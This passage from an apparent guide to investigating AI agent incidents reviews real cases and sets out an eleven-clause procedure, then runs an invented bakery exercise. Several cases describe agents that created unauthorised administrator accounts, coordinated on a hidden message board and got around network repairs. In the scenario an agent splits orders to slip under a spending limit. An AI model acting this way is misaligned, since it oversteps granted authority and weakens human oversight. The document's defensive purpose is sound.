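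After-action reports are useful evidence of what failed, but a long list of lessons may show only that the company records them well. Skryabina and colleagues point out that health exercises and real emergencies keep producing the same lessons, which suggests that organisations often don't act on them. *The Effectiveness of Table-Top Exercises in Improving Pandemic Crisis Preparedness* argues that tabletop exercises work only if organisations carry out the recommendations.

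The most informative measure is the share of corrective actions that pass a retest. Suppose an exercise produces ten corrective actions. Their owners mark eight as complete, the company retests five of those, and four pass. The completion rate is 80 percent, but the company has evidence of a fix for only 40 percent of the problems.

### The case against tabletops

Critics of discussion-based exercises say that talking about an action is a poor test of whether someone can do it. The Manchester survey gives this some support, and exercises under realistic pressure have exposed errors that discussions missed. For example, a drill that requires the operations manager to log in would reveal an expired login that a discussion would probably miss.

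Realistic exercises need not be expensive. *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)* (Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues, 2025) found that simple simulations can give many of the same learning benefits as full-scale exercises. The Emergo Train System, which Exercise Socrates also used, represents patients and staff with figures on boards but still makes participants coordinate under time pressure. The important difference may therefore be whether participants have to act against a clock, so this evidence doesn't support tabletop discussions without one. The two studies also share several researchers, so they confirm each other less strongly than independent studies would.

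Another complaint is that scenarios are too easy. In ITPro's *Simulating attacks*, Adam Harrison of FTI Consulting warns that exercises do little good if they are generic or unrelated to the organisation's risks. Planners have some reason to choose an easy scenario, since a hard one could embarrass their chief executive. It would help if someone outside the response team set the passing standard before the exercise.

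Passing an exercise easily can also leave people overconfident. In Manchester, people who had taken part in exercises felt better trained but did not report a better response. A single pass is also weak evidence that a team is ready. A team that would miss a deadline in three incidents out of ten has a 70 percent chance of meeting it in one drill, and about a one-in-three chance of meeting it in three drills in a row. Facilitators can check for overconfidence by asking participants beforehand how long a task will take, then comparing their estimate with the actual time. Participants who estimate ten minutes and need 45 will probably remember the difference.

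Unannounced drills address several of these objections. In the ITPro article, Chris Taylor of the security company NormCyber compares them to setting off a fire alarm without warning, and recommends them for experienced teams. They show who answers the phone at night, which a meeting arranged weeks ahead can't. But staff who think the incident is real may take a drastic step, such as shutting down a service that customers need, so at least one person who knows about the drill should be watching and able to stop it.

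Live fault injection means deliberately breaking part of a working system. A company could block an agent's logging for five minutes while the agent does harmless work, and see whether anyone notices the missing records. Engineers should test the fault on a copy of the system first, because a badly designed one could cause a real incident.

Tabletops are still a good way to find out that two managers each think the other is in charge, and they take less effort than a surprise drill. It makes sense to use a tabletop to settle who decides and then use drills to check that they can act. A company that has time for only one should probably choose a drill on containing its riskiest agent, since containment fails in ways that people can't see in a discussion.

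### Language models as scenario writers and players

Cost is one reason companies hold few exercises. Hays and White (2023), in *Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain*, report typical prices of $30,000 to $50,000 for an exercise run by an outside firm, and CISA's guidance suggests at least three months of planning. Hays and White propose using a language model to write and lead short "micro-tabletops" for a small team or even one person. In their demonstration, ChatGPT runs a simulated attack on a university and plays the absent staff from communications and human resources.

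The paper shows that this is possible, but it doesn't measure whether anyone learned more or responded better. Its formula scores a team's preparedness by adding ratings for skills, knowledge, resources, cohesion, adaptability and experience. None of those ratings comes from watching the team handle an incident, and the worked example uses invented numbers.

The demonstration also shows a likely problem with letting the model evaluate the players. Hays and White told ChatGPT to be "very critical" of their answers, but it began by calling their approach "thoughtful and comprehensive" before listing improvements. Today's models are far more capable than the 2023 version, and writing a convincing scenario is no longer the difficult part. But a model that flatters the players could still make them overconfident, so a person with a checklist should do the scoring.

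Using a model to play absent colleagues is risky for a different reason. A simulated lawyer is always available and answers immediately, so the exercise can't reveal that the company has no way to reach its real one. Models seem better suited to producing many variations of a scenario, such as the same deletion with a different contributing cause each time, which would make it harder for regular players to memorise the answer.

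A fair test would randomly assign teams to scenarios written by either a person or a model, then give every team the same unannounced drill a month later. Evaluators who didn't know which scenarios each team had used could score the drill. Forty teams would be enough to detect a large difference in how long teams took to contain the agent.

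## A procedure drawn from the cases, and a simulated incident to test it

A company needs a plan for investigating agent failures before it can test one in an exercise, and it has little to copy when writing one. *Open resources for investigating AI incidents*, from AI Investigations, points out that neither Article 73 of the EU's AI Act nor the OECD's reporting framework explains how to investigate. The cases from 2025 and 2026 are a better starting point because they show which steps worked and where the lack of a step did damage.

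### The cases compared

The Hugging Face intrusion has three rows because three groups investigated it with different evidence.

| Case | Who detected it | Who investigated | Records available | Replay | How firm the causal finding is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Outside researchers | Microsoft, which published very little | To the public: a short description and severity scores | None published | The flaw is clear; why the model complied is unknown |
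| Replit | The customer | Replit promised a postmortem but has published none | To the public: posts and screenshots | None published | Good for the shared database, weak for the agent's reasons |
| Hugging Face intrusion: the victim | Hugging Face's security alerts | Hugging Face | Its own logs and some recovered agent logs | No | Firm on actions, incomplete on motive |
| Hugging Face intrusion: the developer | A security alert, after three earlier warnings | OpenAI, with CrowdStrike | Transcripts, training records, staff | Limited, with the main model locked away | Plausible causes, not tested separately |
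| Hugging Face intrusion: the outsiders | They came in afterwards | Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research | About 1,300 transcripts and a message board | No | Fairly firm on the main motive; training was out of scope |
| Anthropic's four incidents | A search of old test runs | Anthropic, with METR to follow | Transcripts, models, training records | Yes | Firm on what changed the behaviour of three models; no single root cause |
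| AISI's incident | A security alert | AISI, with help from Anthropic | Transcripts and models, but no training records | Yes | Firm on one question, open on training |

None of these investigations began with an alert from a tool designed to watch the agents' behaviour. AISI noticed its incident through general monitoring, and Anthropic searched for incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed the intrusion. Better monitors would have helped in some cases. Anthropic found that its coding product's safeguard against dangerous actions would have stopped two of the three incidents it studied in depth.

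Early explanations were unreliable. OpenAI and Anthropic each published one within about a week of discovery and later changed it. AISI also published within a week but left open what the agent had understood, so it had nothing to withdraw.

More records didn't by themselves produce firmer findings. OpenAI reviewed millions of transcripts but did not measure how much each of its four patterns of behaviour had contributed. AISI had 122 runs, but could answer a narrow question well because it could change what the model knew and run it again.

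Five of the seven rows concern hacking tests at AI laboratories or a government institute. The other two, which involve ordinary customers, have the least evidence. A procedure based on these cases will therefore suit laboratories better than ordinary deployers, and some of its rules for them are extrapolations.

### The model procedure

The procedure has eleven clauses, with their wording in italics. The word "judgement" marks a rule or number that no case directly supports.

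**1. Triggers.** *Anyone may open an investigation. The company must open one when an agent causes harm, acts outside its task or permissions, or would have done so if something had not stopped it. An alert counts even if the behaviour looks normal for the task.*

The last sentence comes from 27 June 2026, when OpenAI's on-call staff traced an accurate alert to a hacking test and let the test continue. OpenAI now plans triggers based on behaviour, including attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing another company's security controls. Because none of these requires harm, the triggers will produce many cases. The investigation of a near miss should therefore start with two hours of one person's time (this figure is a judgement), after which the investigation owner can extend or close it.

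**2. Severity.** *The response lead assigns a level within 15 minutes and raises it if new evidence requires.*

| Level | What qualifies | Response (times are judgement) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harm is continuing, or the agent is acting without authority on other people's systems or with the company's money | Halt within ten minutes; tell the accountable executive within an hour |
| 2 | The harm has ended; or only luck or an alert person prevented it; or records are missing or altered | Start a full investigation the same day |
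| 3 | A safeguard prevented harm as designed | One person reviews it within a week |

The 15 minutes come from Microsoft's four-level workflow, which puts unauthorised financial transactions at the top level. It puts gaps in the audit log on the third level, with a day to respond, because nobody has confirmed any harm. That seems too lenient for agents, because it may be impossible to confirm harm without the log, and the agent itself may have caused the gap.

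Near misses also differ in what prevented the harm. In AISI's incident, a maintainer refused the malicious code, and AISI acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on human vigilance. The incident belongs on level 2, because the next maintainer might accept the code.

**3. Authority to halt.** *The response lead or a named deputy can halt any agent without asking anyone. They must do so within ten minutes of a level 1 alert unless they have shown that it is false. They then look for anything the agent left running. Only the accountable executive can approve a restart, after reading a written account of what the agent did.*

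AISI's halt took about an hour and also disabled internal access to its most capable models. The rule on restarts is drawn from OpenAI's case, in which the company resumed its tests on 7 July before its leaders understood the agents' message board. The search for what agents leave behind also matters, because OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and one of them still existed more than seven hours after the responders began stopping runs on 19 July.

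**4. Evidence custody.** *Before anyone restores data, installs a patch or closes an account, the evidence custodian saves the transcript, the agent's files, the exact model version and settings, and the logs of every tool it used. The copies go where neither the agent nor the team running it can change them. The custodian asks outside providers the same day to preserve their logs and the model version. Danger to people overrides this clause.*

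The rule to save evidence before cleaning up comes from the Replit case, where the rollback may have erased evidence, and the OpenAI case, where files saved before a clean-up led investigators to the connection with Hugging Face. Applying the same rule to a small incident is a judgement call, because saving everything may take more effort than the harm justifies.

**5. Timeline.** *The investigation owner keeps one timeline in UTC, with a source for each entry and every gap marked. It starts at the earliest related warning. Somebody checks the records for completeness by tracing a random sample from a separate log.*

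The sampling rule comes from Wijk and colleagues, whose check exposed the gaps in OpenAI's first set of transcripts. They also thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a phase of a large project, and learned only on their third visit that it referred to an agent. They could have caught this sooner by keeping a short list of names and their meanings, which takes little effort.

**6. Competing hypotheses.** *By the end of the first day, the owner lists at least five possible explanations: a malfunction, outside manipulation, an agent pursuing something nobody asked for, an operator's mistake, and a false report. For each, the owner notes which record would count against it. The agent's own explanation settles nothing.*

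The five explanations come from AI Investigations, which also suggests evidence for each. For example, planted text in the agent's input points to manipulation, while permissions wider than anyone intended point to an operator's mistake. Several explanations can be true at once, and the right fix depends on which ones are true, as *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues.

Anthropic's later experiments show that the agent's explanation is weak evidence, because its answers depended on when and how researchers asked. They paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged this peaked at about 88 percent soon after the model committed to its plan, then fell to about 15 percent by its 250th action. The rate rose from 13 to 27 percent when the question came as a private note that the operators would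 not read.

**7. Replay.** *If the model version is available, the model specialist replays the incident from several points, cut off from real systems, and changes one condition at a time. The report gives the number of runs and includes a replay with a neutral change. If nobody can replay the incident, the report says so.*

Anthropic and AISI both learned things from replays that they could not have learned from the transcripts alone. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate, because the AI models that classify the results may be too strict or too lenient across all conditions. A small deployer should do the same. In our judgement, twenty runs per condition can reveal a large effect but are too few to measure a rate precisely.

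**8. Stated confidence.** *The report labels each finding established, probable or unknown, names the record behind it, and separates what investigators saw from what others told them. The first public statement makes no claim about what the agent knew.*

The last sentence is there because Anthropic withdrew a judgement it had made. Wijk and colleagues are a good model for the rest because they write "OpenAI stated" wherever they could not check something. The choice of three labels is a judgement call, and percentages would also work if investigators had enough practice to use them honestly.

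**9. Notification.** *The legal contact tells affected outsiders within 24 hours of learning that the agent was involved (judgement), even if the cause is unknown, and tracks legal deadlines separately.*

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. Anthropic took three days to begin notifying those affected. Until then, any of them that had not noticed the intrusion had no reason to change stolen passwords. Notification can also include help cleaning up. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosts the software project, to remove what the agent had left there and notify the users it had contacted.

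**10. Corrective actions.** *Every contributing cause gets a correction or a written reason for having none. Each correction has one owner, a date and a test. Permissions that create risk expire unless somebody renews them (judgement).*

This clause would produce several corrections for most incidents. AISI's technical report highlights five possible contributing factors, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. One was internet access, a risk that AISI had accepted for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as newer ones became more capable. An expiry date on that decision would have forced someone to reconsider it. OpenAI's published plan for incident response lists four changes but doesn't give a person or a date for any of them, although OpenAI may have both internally.

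**11. Retest.** *Somebody who did not make the correction repeats the incident, with variations, before the investigation closes. They repeat it when the model changes.*

On the day OpenAI brought its rebuilt package service online, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. Three were far too few to prove that the repair worked, though they could easily have looked like proof, and the agents soon got back onto the internet. A useful retest would have given agents time to look for another route.

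### Who does what

| Role | Main duties | What the person should not do |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable executive | Appoints the investigation owner, approves restarts, pays for corrections | Edit the findings |
| Investigation owner | Directs the investigation, signs the findings, follows up corrections | Investigate an agent they built or run |
| Response lead | Halts the agent and restores the service | Close the investigation |
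| Evidence custodian | Saves and hashes copies, controls access to them | Give anyone the only copy |
| Model specialist | Reads transcripts and runs replays | Be the only person to judge what they mean |
| Legal contact | Tracks deadlines, notices and contracts | Decide which causes go into the report |
| Outside reviewer | Checks a sample of the evidence and the reasoning | Rely on a selection of records that nobody has checked |

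The investigation owner is the hardest role to assign. A security team is a natural choice because it has people on call at night and knows how to preserve evidence, but it may treat the agent as an intruder and stop once it has found the way in. OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face intrusion was as much a failure of alignment as of security, so its new plan brings several specialist teams into each response. That is sensible, but listing the teams doesn't establish who is answerable for the result.

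A safety team is better at finding out why a model acted as it did, but it may be examining its own work. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports a finding that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, which is awkward if the people who designed the training also lead the inquiry.

The product team knows the agent's instructions, tools and permissions best, and can usually make corrections fastest. It also has the strongest reason to want the agent running again. An independent unit avoids that conflict of interest, but it costs money, and between incidents its staff may not keep up with how the agents work.

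A large company would probably do best with a small independent unit that owns investigations and borrows specialists from the other three. Security would still lead the response. This is a judgement, because no published case compares the options.

Whichever unit a company chooses, it should appoint the owner before anyone classifies the incident. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warns that how a company categorises an issue can affect who responds to it. If security incidents go to one team and product faults to another, the company chooses its investigators based on a first guess about the cause.

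The reviewer needs time and access, and a company should agree to both before it needs a review. METR's agreement with Anthropic is much better than its terms at OpenAI. It lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. It also covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information.

#### A company with three people

Suppose a shop has an owner, a bookkeeper and a programmer who set up its agent. The programmer must be both response lead and model specialist, because nobody else can do either job. The shop's owner is the accountable executive and keeps a lawyer's phone number. That leaves the bookkeeper as investigation owner and evidence custodian.

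The bookkeeper may not understand the transcript but can keep the timeline, insist on a source for each claim, and ask why the agent had a particular password. Separating the roles matters most for the programmer, who might otherwise investigate their own settings. An engineer from another small firm could act as outside reviewer for a day, in return for the same favour later.

A one-person company cannot separate the roles. That person can still send a copy of the evidence and its hashes to an accountant or lawyer on the first day, which keeps a version that the person cannot later change by accident.

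Small companies also need a model whose safety filters won't block it from processing the evidence. Wijk and colleagues had trouble with these filters even when they used OpenAI's own model on OpenAI's premises, until the company switched the filters off for them. SANS advises small teams to buy access to a suitable model from a provider rather than buy their own chips, and to approve the arrangement before an incident.

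### An invented incident: the purchasing agent

The company, the events and all the results in this exercise are invented. A bakery chain with 60 shops uses an agent to reorder flour. The agent can spend up to €500 on an order, and a buyer has to approve anything larger.

On Monday night, an update to the company's stock software changes the unit for flour from kilograms to 25-kilogram sacks. The agent now reads a shop's stock of 40 sacks, or 1,000 kilograms, as 40 kilograms. A buyer has told the agent to make sure no shop runs out over the holiday weekend. On Tuesday morning, the agent calculates that each shop needs €1,800 worth of flour.

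The agent asks for approval, but the request goes to a buyer on leave, whose automatic reply reads "please use your judgement for anything urgent". In its chain of thought, the agent cites this as permission. It splits each shop's flour into four orders of €450, just below the limit. From 09:00 it places four orders a minute, so by 10:00 it will have placed 240, worth €108,000.

The designers plant 20 facts for the players to find:

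- **What happened (6):** when the orders began; their rate; the price of each; the splitting; the total at the halt; and the 12 orders that had already left the warehouse.
- **Contributing causes (7):** the change of unit; the agent's misreading of it; a limit on each order with no limit on the total; an approval request that only an absent buyer received; the automatic reply that the agent cited; a summary by the scaffold that dropped an instruction to query unusual quantities; and a smaller burst of orders three weeks earlier that the finance team had ignored.
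- **Records and access (4):** two orders are in the supplier's log but not in the transcript; the model provider keeps logs for only 14 days; the provider replaced the model on the previous Friday; and the agent's account could also change delivery addresses, although it never did.
- **Questions nobody can answer (3):** whether the agent knew that the buyer would object to the splitting; whether the previous model would have done the same; and whether the earlier burst had the same cause.

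The players receive five injects:

| Scenario time | Inject | Decision it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | The card company tells a finance clerk that 40 orders have gone through in ten minutes | Does anyone declare a level 1 incident and halt the agent? |
| 09:25 | A shop manager, who has seen the wrong stock figure, begs the clerk to keep the orders coming | Do the players halt the agent in spite of a business reason to wait? |
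| 10:05 | An employee passes on the agent's explanation that the supplier had warned of a shortage | Do they look for the warning, which does not exist? |
| 10:30 | The supplier offers to cancel undelivered orders if it can close the agent's account at once, which would erase the order history | Do they save the history first? |
| 13:00 | The model specialist reports replays: the agent split orders in 15 of 20 runs, but in only 1 of 20 when the limit applied to each shop's total | Do they conclude that the wording contributed, without claiming to know what the agent intended? |

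### Scoring the first run

| Measure | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Planted facts found | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| Stated findings that were correct | 14 of 18 | 78% |
| Findings labelled "established" that were correct | 11 of 12 | 92% |
| Findings labelled "probable" that were correct | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Time from the alert to the halt | 35 minutes; target 10 | 25 minutes late |
| Order history saved before the account closed | Yes | Pass |

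The evaluators need the first two scores together because a team could find all 20 facts by writing down every possibility, even though many of its statements would be wrong. A team could also explain almost nothing and still have every statement correct, by reporting only one fact it was certain of.

The players found all six facts about what happened, but only four of the seven contributing causes. They never asked to see the approval mailbox, so they missed the absent buyer and the automatic reply. They also never requested the exact input the model received, and wrongly stated that the missing instruction had been in it.

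The players' worst mistake was concluding that the agent had deliberately evaded the limit, which was the only wrong finding they labelled "established". The replays showed only that the wording of the limit mattered. The players also wrote that the previous model would have behaved properly and that the agent's account could only place orders.

The delay in halting the agent was the most expensive failure. The clerk saw the alert at 09:10, but under clause 3 only the response lead or the deputy could halt the agent. The response lead was on a flight. The deputy answered at 09:35 and spent ten minutes asking shops whether they needed the flour. At four actions a minute, the agent placed 100 more orders, worth €45,000, in the 25 minutes beyond the target.

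### Changing the clause and testing it again

The company could appoint a second deputy, but that person might also be unavailable. It rewrites the start of clause 3 instead:

*Whoever receives a level 1 alert can halt the agent at once, and tells the response lead afterwards. The company will not discipline anyone for a halt that turns out to be unnecessary.*

The head of IT has until 15 May to give every finance clerk a way to suspend the agent's ordering account. The company also adds approval mailboxes and the model's exact input to the records the custodian must save under clause 4.

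Giving more people the power to halt an agent will lead to more unnecessary halts. That is worth accepting for this agent, because a needless 20-minute halt only delays some flour. But halting an agent that schedules hospital transport could hurt someone. The company should list any such agents in advance and give staff a safer alternative to halting them, such as requiring a person to approve each action.

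The second run takes place in June. The players would remember the answers to the flour scenario, so the designers write a new one about an agent that issues refunds. They again plant 20 facts and have the agent take four actions a minute. A different clerk is on duty, and the alert arrives at 16:40 on a Friday. The clerk has to suspend a test account on the real system.

This time the clerk halts the agent after 6 minutes. The agent has issued 24 refunds since the alert, whereas it could have issued 140 in 35 minutes. The players find 15 of the 20 facts, one more than before, which doesn't show that they have become better investigators. But they do request the model's exact input, which was the purpose of the change to clause 4. Other clerks might be slower, so the company repeats the timed part on two other shifts.

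The designers also included a false alarm, a legitimate burst of refunds after a shop closes early. The clerk halts the agent again, as the new clause allows. But the agent stays idle for 50 minutes, because only the accountable executive can approve a restart and she is in a meeting. The company amends clause 3 once more, so that the response lead can restart an agent after showing that an alert was false, and schedules another drill to check that this exception doesn't let a real incident resume.
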